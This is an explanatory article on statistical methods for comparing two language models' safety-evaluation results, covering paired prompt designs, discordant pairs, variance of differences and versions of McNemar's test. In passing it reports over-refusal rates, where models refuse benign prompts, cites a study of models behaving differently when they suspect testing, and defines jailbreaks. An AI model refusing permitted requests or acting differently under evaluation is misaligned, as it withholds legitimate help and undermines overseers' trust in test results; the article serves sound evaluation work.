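# Testing whether two models differ in safety: paired designs and significance tests

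## What does it mean to compare two models on the same prompts?

In a safety evaluation, researchers send a language model a set of prompts and count how often its answers show a specified behaviour, usually refusing a request or giving a harmful answer. Developers run these evaluations before a release and often publish the new model's results next to the previous version's. Outside researchers use them to rank models or to check whether a change has made a model less safe. The results are usually one percentage per model, and readers compare two models by subtracting one percentage from the other.

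The gap between the two models' results may reflect a real difference between them. It may also arise by chance, because the set happens to contain prompts on which one model does badly, or because a model gave a few unlucky answers that it would not repeat. Statistical tests help judge whether chance alone could explain the gap. The tests are usually more precise when both models have answered the same prompts under the same conditions, which is called a paired design, because the results can then be compared prompt by prompt.

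### From prompts to a safety rate

A safety rate is the share of prompts on which a model shows the stated behaviour. Measuring it requires a set of prompts, an answer to each prompt and a label for each answer. A typical example is *SafeStart* (2026), which tests whether models become less safe when an operator runs fewer of their internal sub-networks to save computation. *SafeStart* sent 472 harmful requests to each version of a model, and a second model, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled every answer safe or harmful. The rate for each version is the share of its 472 answers labelled harmful. Two people also labelled 587 of the answers without knowing which condition had produced them, and they agreed with each other on 97.3%.

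*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 openly available models, used three labels rather than two: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. A model that does not refuse a harmful prompt may still answer it harmlessly, so the refusal rate and the harmful-answer rate need not add up to 100%. The audit used two different models as judges to label the responses. Their figures for refusals of harmless prompts were very similar, but their verdicts on harmful answers differed substantially.

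A model's safety score also depends on the marking rule. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing), Anthropic describes its grading of responses to harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Many of the answers it flagged actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them and reported a higher pass rate for the same model. The choice of rule distorts a comparison least when the same judge applies the same rule to both models.

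### Harmful prompts and benign prompts

A model should refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones, and researchers call refusing a benign prompt over-refusal. Some prompt sets contain both kinds, including the one that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in *XSTEST* (2023). A claim that one model "refuses more" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of prompt it refers to.

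Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests on which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm, was 96.34% for Opus 5 and 97.46% for Opus 4.8, so the newer model did slightly worse. It did better on benign requests about sensitive subjects, refusing 0.09% of them, while Opus 4.8 refused 0.35%. (All four figures are for the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds.) Whether Opus 5 is an improvement depends on how much weight a reader gives to each kind of error, which can't be determined by a significance test.

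The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas gives little reason to expect a model's over-refusal rate to predict its rate of harmful compliance. The correlation between the two across their 21 models was −0.032, although a sample that small can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. Individual results show that a model can refuse many benign prompts and still answer toxic ones unsafely. On OR-Bench, a public set of prompts, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, 0.80% and 0.16%.

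Some evaluators combine results on harmful and harmless prompts, and others keep them separate. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines them, so a model's score reflects the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports a "refuse" score for hazardous biology prompts and a separate "permit" score for benign ones. Its 542 prompts also include a middle tier, on risky topics that SecureBio thinks verified researchers should have access to, where the right response depends on who is asking. Separate scores are the safer choice for a significance test, because a combined score can stay level while a model becomes more permissive on both kinds of prompt. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which examines whether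 models act differently when a prompt suggests that someone is testing them, reports separate tests on 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

### The paired table

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A developer sends 400 harmful prompts to an old model and a new one, takes one answer per prompt from each, and labels every answer harmful or safe. The safety rate is the share of prompts that a model answers harmfully, so lower is better.

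| | New model: harmful | New model: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: harmful | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Old model: safe | 6 | 354 | 360 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The totals at the edges give the percentages that a developer would publish. The old model answered 40 of 400 prompts harmfully, or 10%, and the new model 28 of 400, or 7%. The new model's rate is 3 percentage points lower.

The four inner cells also show where the models agreed and disagreed. Both models gave a harmful answer on 22 prompts, and neither did on 354. The other 24 are discordant pairs. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), an audit of models that produce links to scam sites, defines these as prompts on whose safety two models disagree. The discordance rate is their share of the set, 6%. Only the old model failed on 18 of them, and only the new one failed on 6. The net change is 18 − 6 = 12 prompts out of 400, which is the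 same 3-point difference as before.

In a set of n prompts, suppose both models answer a prompts harmfully, only the old model answers b harmfully, and only the new model answers c harmfully. The old model's rate of harmful answers is (a + b)/n and the new model's is (a + c)/n. The old model's rate minus the new model's is (b − c)/n, because a cancels. Prompts on which the models agree therefore affect the difference only by counting towards n.

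The published percentages fix b − c, but they do not fix b and c themselves. Here is a second constructed table with the same totals:

| | New model: harmful | New model: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: harmful | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Old model: safe | 24 | 336 | 360 |
| Total | 28 | 372 | 400 |

In the second table, the rates are still 10% and 7% and the net change is still 12 prompts, but there are now 60 discordant pairs and the discordance rate is 15%. The new model avoids 36 of the old model's failures and adds 24 of its own, compared with 18 and 6 in the first table. A company about to replace the old model would probably want to know about those 24 new failures, which the overall rates don't show.

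Many other tables fit the same percentages. The number of prompts that both models answer harmfully could be anything from 0 to 28, so the number of discordant pairs could be anything from 68 down to 12. One more figure, such as the number of discordant pairs, would determine the whole table.

A paired comparison requires the two models to face the same conditions as well as the same prompts. SecureBio found that the same model, given the same prompts on different days, can respond differently. The evaluation can also change between reports. Claude Fable 5's harmless response rate on Anthropic's consumer website is 98.51% in the company's July 2026 card and 99.54% in its September card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations. This shift of about one percentage point is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on harmful requests. Comparing one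 model's figure from an old card with another's from a new one is therefore not a paired comparison, even if the prompts overlap heavily.

### The statistical terms

A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement of no difference that the data might provide evidence against. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the old and new models have the same underlying rate of harmful answers.

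The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the one observed. If neither model were safer, a discordant prompt would be equally likely to go against either, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value for the first table is then the chance that 24 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 6, and for the second, that 60 tosses split at least as unevenly as 36 to 24. The exact form of McNemar's test uses this calculation. An 18–6 split is less likely to happen by chance, so the first table is stronger evidence of a difference, even though both tables show a 3-point difference.

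By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Scam2Prompt* takes such a value to indicate that a disparity between models is systematic and not due to random variance. This is a little too strong, because a test at this threshold will still give a significant result up to one time in twenty when the two models are equally safe. The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large or important a difference is.

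The *standard error* is how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n prompts. With 400 prompts, it is 1.5 percentage points for the old model's 10% and about 1.3 points for the new model's 7%.

A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which gives roughly 7.1% to 12.9% for the old model and 4.5% to 9.5% for the new one. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true rate. The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the models are equal. The difference between the rates has its own standard error, which in a paired design depends on the discordant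 pairs, and the two separate intervals contain no information about those pairs.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers often plan for 80% power, so they expect to miss a real difference of that size one time in five. In an evaluation with low power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

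### These prompts, or prompts like them

The phrase "if researchers repeated the evaluation" could mean sending the same 400 prompts again or collecting 400 new prompts of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The paper discusses correct answers, but the distinction also applies to harmful ones.

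Miller takes the second view. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population", and splits the variance of a measured rate into two parts. One part comes from the random choice of questions. The other is answer noise, which arises because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Both parts matter for a claim about the population, but only answer noise matters for a claim about the fixed set.

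The standard error can depend on whether the result is meant to describe a fixed set of prompts or the population they were drawn from. Suppose the old model's 10% comes from 40 prompts that it always answers harmfully and 360 that it never does. A rerun on the same prompts would give exactly 10% again, so the standard error for the fixed set is zero. A new sample could contain a few more or a few fewer prompts that the model answers harmfully, so the standard error for the population is 1.5 points. Now suppose instead that every prompt has the same 10% chance of a harmful answer. A rerun on the old prompts would vary as much as a run on new ones, so the standard error is 1.5 points for both the fixed set and the population. These cases can't be distinguished from one answer per prompt, because both would produce about 40 harmful answers in 400.

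The choice of target can change whether two models differ significantly. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are larger. In the 400-prompt example, if each model always gave the same answer to a given prompt, the new model's advantage of 12 prompts on this set would be known exactly and need no test, but it might not hold on other prompts.

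A developer who reruns a fixed suite before each release to see whether the new version fails on fewer of its prompts is asking only about those prompts. The claim that a new model "is safer" extends beyond the suite, so it needs the wider margin of error. It also assumes that the prompts resemble a random sample from some population, which is often doubtful for safety prompts. For example, experts with doctorates wrote SecureBio's 542 prompts rather than drawing them at random from the requests that people send to models. The natural population for such a set is the prompts that the same experts might equally well have written, and a standard error does not account for how those differ from what users actually ask.

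## Why does using the same prompts make a comparison more sensitive?

Some prompts draw harmful answers from many models and others from almost none. A set of 400 prompts may happen to contain more of the first kind than usual, which makes it harder. If two models answer separate sets, one can look worse only because its set was harder. If they answer the same set, a harder set tends to raise both models' rates of harmful answers, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of the effect. How much it removes depends on the item-level correlation, which is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts.

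### The variance of a difference

If a harmful answer scores 1 and a safe answer scores 0, a model's average score is its rate of harmful answers. For a rate p, the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average, is p(1 − p). The variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error introduced earlier.

Write p₁ for the old model's rate and p₂ for the new model's. If each model answers its own set of n prompts, luck in one set has no bearing on luck in the other, and the two variances simply add:

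unpaired variance = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n

In the 400-prompt example, the old model's rate is 10% and the new model's is 7%. The bracketed term is 0.0900 + 0.0651 = 0.1551, so the standard error of the 3-point difference is √(0.1551/400), or 1.97 percentage points.

If both models answer the same prompts, the formula gains a term:

paired variance = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2 × Cov] / n

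Cov is the covariance, which here is the share of prompts that both models answer harmfully minus p₁ × p₂, the share expected if their failures were unrelated. The formula subtracts it twice because (A − B)² contains the term −2AB. In the first of the two invented tables, both models failed on 22 prompts, or 5.5% of the set. Unrelated failures at rates of 10% and 7% would coincide on only 0.7%. The covariance is therefore 0.055 − 0.007 = 0.048, and subtracting twice that from 0.1551 leaves 0.0591. The standard error falls to 1.22 points.

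Using the paired standard error changes the conclusion. A 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points with the unpaired standard error, and from 0.6 to 5.4 points with the paired one. Only the paired interval excludes zero, although both intervals use the same answers and labels.

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and 0.1551 is about 2.6 times 0.0591. So an evaluation that gave each model its own prompts would need about 1,050 per model to match the precision of this one with 400 shared prompts.

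Dividing the covariance by √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)) gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.63 here. When the two rates are about equal, a paired comparison is as precise as an unpaired one with 1/(1 − correlation) times as many prompts per model. That is twice as many at a correlation of 0.5, five times as many at 0.8 and ten times as many at 0.9.

Miller gives a version of the formula for readers who have each model's standard error and the correlation but not the individual results:

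paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

He recommends that evaluators publish the correlation for this reason, along with the difference and its paired standard error. In one worked example, where two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, he states that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half. The error carries over into his example of how many questions an evaluation needs.

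### The same formula in discordant pairs

The paired variance can also be found without any covariance. Subtract the new model's score from the old model's on each prompt. The result is 1 on the b prompts where only the old model failed, −1 on the c prompts where only the new model failed, and 0 everywhere else. These differences average (b − c)/n, and their squares average (b + c)/n. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so:

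paired variance = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

In the example, this is (0.06 − 0.0009)/400, which again gives a standard error of 1.22 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same expression by counting the questions on which each model beats the other.

The first term in the bracket is the discordance rate, and the second is the square of the net change, which is usually tiny. The precision of a paired comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how often the two models disagree. When the two failure rates are fixed, high correlation is equivalent to low discordance, because each additional prompt on which both models fail removes one discordant pair in each direction. The table shows several ways 400 prompts could produce failure rates of 10% and 7%.

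| Prompts both models answer harmfully | Discordant pairs | Correlation | Paired standard error (points) | Unpaired prompts that one shared prompt is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| 22 | 24 | 0.63 | 1.22 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 44 | 0.30 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.04 | 1.93 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 68 | −0.09 | 2.06 | 0.92 |

The rows with 24 and 60 discordant pairs correspond to the two tables in the previous section. With 60, the two models' failures are almost unrelated, so the paired standard error is only slightly below the unpaired 1.97.

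### When pairing helps little

Pairing has no benefit when the two models' results are uncorrelated. When the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison slightly less sensitive, because a set of prompts that happens to be hard for one model tends to be easy for the other, so the difference between their rates varies more than it would with separate sets. An evaluator who has already used shared prompts should still use the paired formula in this case, because the unpaired one would understate the error.

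When failures are rare, a negative correlation between the two models' results reduces sensitivity only slightly. At failure rates of 10% and 7%, for example, the correlation can't fall below −0.09. A strongly negative correlation requires higher failure rates. It can arise when a test mixes harmful and benign prompts and scores whether the model responded appropriately, because a cautious model would fail mostly on the benign prompts and a permissive model mostly on the harmful ones. This is another reason to analyse the two kinds of prompt separately.

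The correlation cannot reach 1 when the two models have different failure rates. In the example, one model fails on 28 prompts and the other on 40, so there are at least 12 discordant pairs and the correlation can be at most 0.82, the value in the top row of the table. For failure rates p₁ > p₂, the maximum correlation is √[p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂))].

The limit can be severe on real safety prompts. The *Do-Not-Answer* page from AIMS, a research group at Stanford University, gives results for six older models on 938 prompts that a model ought to refuse. Rates of harmful answers range from 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 9.1% for ChatGLM2, so the correlation between those two models' results can't exceed 0.17. Pairing could reduce the standard error of their difference only from 0.96 percentage points to 0.92. That hardly matters here, because any test would detect a difference of 8.8 points.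 Extra precision is useful for a gap as small as the one between GPT-4 (2.4%) and Claude (1.7%), whose results could have a correlation of up to 0.84.

Low failure rates also leave few prompts on which models can disagree. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 77 models on 1,000 prompts from the Anthropic Red Team set, and 67 of the models answered safely more than 95% of the time. Any two of those 67 fail on fewer than 50 prompts each, so they have fewer than 100 discordant pairs even if they never fail on the same prompt. About three-quarters of the possible pairings of the 77 models are between two of these 67. The standard errors for these comparisons are small in percentage points, but the differences that evaluators hope to find are also small.

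### Prompt difficulty and answer noise

Miller separates the effect of the prompts from answer noise by writing each score as the sum of two parts. The first is the average score the model would get on that prompt over many attempts. If the score records whether an answer is harmful, this average is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt. The second part is answer noise, the random deviation from that average on a particular attempt.

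The variance of a single score splits in the same way. If p now stands for the underlying probability on one prompt, and E[ ] for an average over all prompts, then:

variance of a score = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Var(p) measures how much the probability differs from prompt to prompt, and E[p(1 − p)] is the answer noise. Only the first part can correlate across models. Two models may both find a prompt difficult, but each generates its answer separately, so an unlucky answer from one gives no information about whether the other will be unlucky too. If q stands for the second model's probability on the same prompt, the paired variance becomes:

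paired variance = [Var(p − q) + E[p(1 − p)] + E[q(1 − q)]] / n

Pairing reduces the prompt term from Var(p) + Var(q) to Var(p − q), which is zero if the models differ by the same amount on every prompt. Pairing does not change the two noise terms, but averaging several answers to each prompt reduces them.

A model will usually show discordant pairs when compared with an exact copy of itself. If the model answers a given prompt harmfully with probability p, the original answers harmfully and the copy safely with probability p(1 − p), and the opposite result is equally likely. The expected discordance rate across prompts is therefore 2E[p(1 − p)].

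What this amounts to depends on how the probabilities are spread. Take a model with a 10% rate of harmful answers on 400 prompts:

- If it always fails on 40 prompts and never on the rest, two copies will have no discordant pairs and a correlation of 1.
- If it fails half the time on 80 prompts and never on the rest, the copies will have about 40 discordant pairs and a correlation of about 0.44.
- If it has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt, they will have about 72 discordant pairs and a correlation of about zero.

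Evidence that two models differ comes from how unevenly the discordant pairs split between those where only the first model fails and those where only the second does, not from their number alone.

A model's results can differ between two runs on the same prompts. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in word choice) at zero. When they collected some of the answers again, a model's labels changed on a median of 2.8% of the Do-Not-Answer prompts. At that rate, comparing a model with itself on 400 prompts would give about 11 discordant pairs.

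On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, the median was 25%. The researchers scored that benchmark with a similarity measure and a cut-off, so a small change in wording could change an answer's label. Measured answer noise therefore includes instability in the labelling as well as in the model. In the same data, two catalogue entries with different names disagreed with each other on 8.0–9.4% of prompts, while repeated runs of each entry disagreed on 10.0–10.2%. The researchers concluded that both names probably led to the same model.

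Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise unless the low temperature is itself the subject of study. In one of his examples, the probabilities of a correct answer on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between questions is 1/12 and the answer noise is 1/6. At temperature zero the model gives its more likely answer every time, so its answer to each question is either consistently right or consistently wrong. This removes the noise but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, which was the total before, and averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce any of it.

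### Measurements on correctness tests

How much pairing helps in practice depends on how real models behave. Wang has made the largest set of measurements, using millions of results on individual questions from tests of mathematics, programming and similar skills. Wang calculated the paired standard error for every possible pair of models on each test, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and looked for patterns among pairs of models with similar scores.

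On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models was close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is again the model's overall rate. For two models with equal rates, the unpaired standard error is √2 times SE(A), so the rule implies that pairing roughly halves the variance and that the correlation between single answers is about 0.5. Pairing helps slightly more in the invented 400-prompt example, where the paired standard error is 1.22 points. The rule would give 1.5 points using the old model's rate or 1.3 using the new one's.

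Wang explains the pattern with a simple statistical model. It assumes that two models have the same probability of answering any given question correctly, and that these probabilities follow a U-shaped beta distribution across questions, so the models get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Two such models would disagree on a share p(1 − p) of the questions, as the rule requires. All of this disagreement would be answer noise, because their probabilities are identical.

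In comparisons of real models, answer noise usually exceeded the variation between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the part of the paired standard error that came from the choice of questions was typically less than half as large as the part that came from answer noise. It was about a sixth as large when two training runs that began from the same model were compared on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Which part is larger can depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, which tests reasoning about code, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same, much as Miller's example would suggest.

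For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang works out how large an observed difference must be to reach p < 0.05 when models solve about half the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, several answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, several answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

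Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes the luck of which questions each model received, while averaging reduces the noise in the answers. A true difference exactly at one of these thresholds would produce a significant result only about half the time, so the thresholds are smaller than the minimum detectable difference as evaluators normally define it.

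The rule has exceptions, including multiple-choice tests on which models are close to guessing. Two outliers on SWE-bench Verified came from a system that applied a fixed filter where others would have generated a new answer. Something similar could happen in safety testing if two versions of a model share an input filter, because the prompts it blocks would never be discordant.

Wang notes that all the data come from correctness tests and that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. Safety prompts call for caution because failure rates are often a few per cent, far below the 50% in the HumanEval example. Developers also train models specifically to refuse certain requests, which could make the models' answers to those requests either more or less consistent than their answers to programming problems.

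### Correlations on safety prompts

Measuring a correlation requires each model's result on each prompt, and such data are increasingly public. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* lists 270 benchmarks with results for individual items, including some safety benchmarks. Its table for XSTest, a set of benign and unsafe prompts by Röttger and colleagues, has results from 81 models on all 450 prompts. Anyone could use this table to calculate the correlation for each pair of models, but the page does not list them.

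It does report a fit of the Rasch model, which gives every prompt a single difficulty and every AI model a single ability. After being fitted to 80% of the results, the Rasch model distinguished right responses from wrong ones in the remaining 20% with a score of 0.899, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of that accuracy comes from some AI models being better than others overall. The rest suggests that the same prompts are hard for most AI models, which would make the pairwise correlations generally positive.

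The Do-Not-Answer results contain a clear case of shared difficulty. The six models gave harmful answers to an average of 3.4% of the prompts, but five of the six gave an answer labelled harmful when asked to explain sexual fetishes in detail. If the models failed independently, five of them would almost never fail on the same prompt in a set of this size. (Whether that answer is really harmful is another matter, and a strict marking rule can itself create correlation by failing every model on the same prompt.)

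The available figures for current commercial models are less direct. *FalseReject* (2025), a resource for reducing over-refusal, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and that GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused. So for every 100 prompts GPT-4.5 refused, Claude refused about 87. Both models refused 67 of these prompts, and only one model refused each of the other 53 (the discordant pairs). The correlation between their refusals also depends on how many prompts neither model refused. It can't be above about 0.72, and it would be nearer 0.6 if GPT-4.5 had refused 30% of the set. Refusals by models from different developers may therefore be quite strongly correlated, and pairing would still make the comparison considerably more sensitive.

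Similar overall scores do not guarantee a high correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-prompt test could not tell apart on any of their eight benchmarks. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 prompts, and no pair of models in the study disagreed on fewer than 284. Some of these disagreements are answer noise. If the 25% rate of self-disagreement held across all 817 TruthfulQA prompts, that benchmark alone would contribute about 200 disagreements. Enough disagreements remain to show that models can reach the same score by failing on different prompts.

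The most direct evidence on whether close versions correlate more than unrelated models comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Jailbreaks are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers trained families of small models, mostly with one billion parameters, and collected 20 answers from each model to every prompt. They then calculated how far the models' rates of non-refusal correlated across prompts, with a correction that removes answer noise:

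| What the two models shared | Correlation after removing answer noise |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Closely related models do correlate more. Most of the drop in correlation comes from repeating pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on a large body of text), even with the same data. A developer who updates only the later stages of training should therefore expect a higher correlation than one who pretrains a new model from scratch.

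We don't know how far these figures apply to commercial releases. The 0.984 is for models that differed only in the order of their later training examples, whereas a real update usually changes the examples too. The 0.779 is for models that had different pretraining data but the same architecture and safety training. Models from different developers share neither, so 0.779 may be too high for them.

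Research outside safety also finds that models make similar errors, but it measures other things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if they share characteristics or are both accurate. That result does not show whether they fail on the same questions, which is what matters for pairing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. An error there is the gap between a forecast and what happened. A surprising event pushes all three errors the same way, so the correlations are a poor guide to how often two models would both give a harmful answer.

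The correlations that Chang and colleagues report overstate the benefit of pairing when an evaluator collects only one answer per prompt, because they are corrected to remove the noise in single answers. As a rough guide, Wang's beta pattern implies that half the variance of a single answer is noise. The correlation between single answers would then be half the corrected figure, or about 0.49 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.39 for models with different data. With equal failure rates, each shared prompt would be worth about 2.0 unpaired prompts in the first case and 1.6 in the second. If the evaluator averaged away all the answer noise, those figures would rise to about 60 and 4.5. Nobody has shown that the beta pattern holds for jailbreak prompts, so the exact numbers could be well off. But with one answer per prompt, noise hides most of the extra similarity between close versions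 of a model, so developers comparing such versions benefit most from collecting several answers per prompt.

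## How does McNemar's test work, and which version should be used?

McNemar's test checks whether discordant pairs split too unevenly to be plausibly explained by chance. In *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, McNemar (1947) gave two formulas for comparing proportions that are correlated because they come from the same people, and noted that one is equivalent to a chi-square test. In a safety evaluation, prompts replace the people, and the two models' answers to each prompt replace the two measurements of each person.

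### Why only the discordant pairs count

If the old and new models have the same probability of answering a particular prompt harmfully, a discordant result is equally likely to count against either, as when a model is compared with its own copy. This is true whatever the probability is, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it, and it doesn't matter if some prompts are much harder than others. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical AI agents, uses this argument to show that the exact version of the test is valid even when a model's answers vary and the evaluator collects only one per case.

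Swapping the names "old" and "new" on a single prompt also shows why prompts on which the models agree drop out. If the models do not differ, the swapped result was just as likely as the real one. The swap changes nothing on a prompt that both models answered safely, but on a discordant prompt it turns a point against the old model into a point against the new one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses similar reasoning to derive the test. Under the null hypothesis, only the split of the discordant pairs is random, and it follows the same distribution as coin tosses.

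The test measures net change, so it can miss differences that cancel out. If a new model fixed 12 failures on prompts about drugs and introduced 12 on prompts about weapons, the discordant pairs would split 12 to 12 and the p-value would be 1. *Instability Floors* warns about this cancellation. An evaluator who expects it can test each category separately, although each test will then have fewer discordant pairs.

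### Four ways to calculate the p-value

In the 400-prompt example, 18 prompts got a harmful answer from only the old model (b = 18), and 6 got one from only the new model (c = 6).

The *exact* version is the coin-toss calculation described earlier. Of the 2²⁴ (16,777,216) equally likely sequences of 24 tosses, 190,051 contain six heads or fewer, a probability of 0.0113. An equally uneven split in the other direction would also have been evidence of a difference, so the test doubles this probability, giving p = 0.0227.

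The *chi-square* version replaces the coin-toss distribution with a normal curve. The number of heads in b + c tosses has a mean of (b + c)/2 and a variance of (b + c)/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The square of z is the chi-square statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c). Here it is 12²/24 = 6.0, which gives p = 0.014.

The *continuity-corrected* version, which A. L. Edwards proposed in 1948, subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it. This adjusts for using a continuous normal curve to approximate whole-number counts. The statistic falls to 11²/24 = 5.04 and the p-value rises to 0.025, close to the exact result.

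The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split, in the observed direction, from the exact p-value. A split of 18 to 6 against the old model has a probability of 0.0080, so the mid-p value is 0.0227 − 0.0080 = 0.0146. This includes half the probability of a result exactly as uneven as the one observed, and all the probability of anything more uneven.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
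|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 12²/24 = 6.0 | 0.014 |
| Mid-p | Exact value minus 0.0080 | 0.015 |
| Exact | 2 × 190,051/2²⁴ | 0.023 |
| Continuity-corrected | 11²/24 = 5.04 | 0.025 |
| Unpaired two-proportion test | 40/400 against 28/400 | 0.13 |

The difference is significant under all four versions of McNemar's test, but not under the unpaired test. When two models' failures overlap this much, an unpaired test at the 5% threshold would wrongly find a difference between equally safe models only about 0.2% of the time. Because it is so cautious, it also misses many real differences.

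Pairing does not guarantee a significant result. In the second invented table, where the discordant pairs split 36 to 24, the chi-square version gives 12²/60 = 2.4 and p = 0.12.

### Which version makes the fewest mistakes?

A good test should rarely find a difference between equally safe models but usually find a real one. The conventional advice is to use the chi-square version for large samples and the exact version for small ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, tested that advice on 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs. Rather than simulate random data, they listed every possible result in each scenario and added up the probabilities of those that were significant under each version.

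| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate | Pairs needed for 80% power at a 25-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.4% | 42 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 49 |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.6% | 50 |

The chi-square version exceeded the intended 5% false-positive rate in 29% of the scenarios, but never by much. The mid-p version never exceeded it, although no mathematical guarantee prevents it from doing so. The exact version's false-positive rate was usually far below 5%, which made it less able to detect real differences. It needed 49 pairs where mid-p needed 43. (These figures are averages over 15 settings, and Fagerland and colleagues warn against using them to plan a study.)

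They recommend mid-p for general use and the chi-square version for anyone who can accept slightly too many false positives. They advise against ever using the exact or continuity-corrected version. They also tested a more elaborate exact method that considers every possible table with the same total number of pairs, counting those that agree. It performed about as well as mid-p but requires specialist software.

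The exact version keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for any number of discordant pairs. With 24 discordant pairs, a split of 18 to 6 is significant but 17 to 7 is not (p = 0.064). Equally safe models would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 in 2.3% of cases, so that is the false-positive rate. Under the mid-p and chi-square versions, 17 to 7 is also significant, with p-values of 0.043 and 0.041. But equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven in 6.4% of cases, so both versions exceed the 5% limit.

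Whether that matters depends on what counts as repeating the evaluation. Nobody fixes the number of discordant pairs in advance, and a new run might have 20 or 29. The mid-p version would be slightly too lenient for some numbers and too strict for others, but its false-positive rate averaged over all of them would be close to 5% or below. Fagerland and colleagues use this average, which seems right for most model comparisons.

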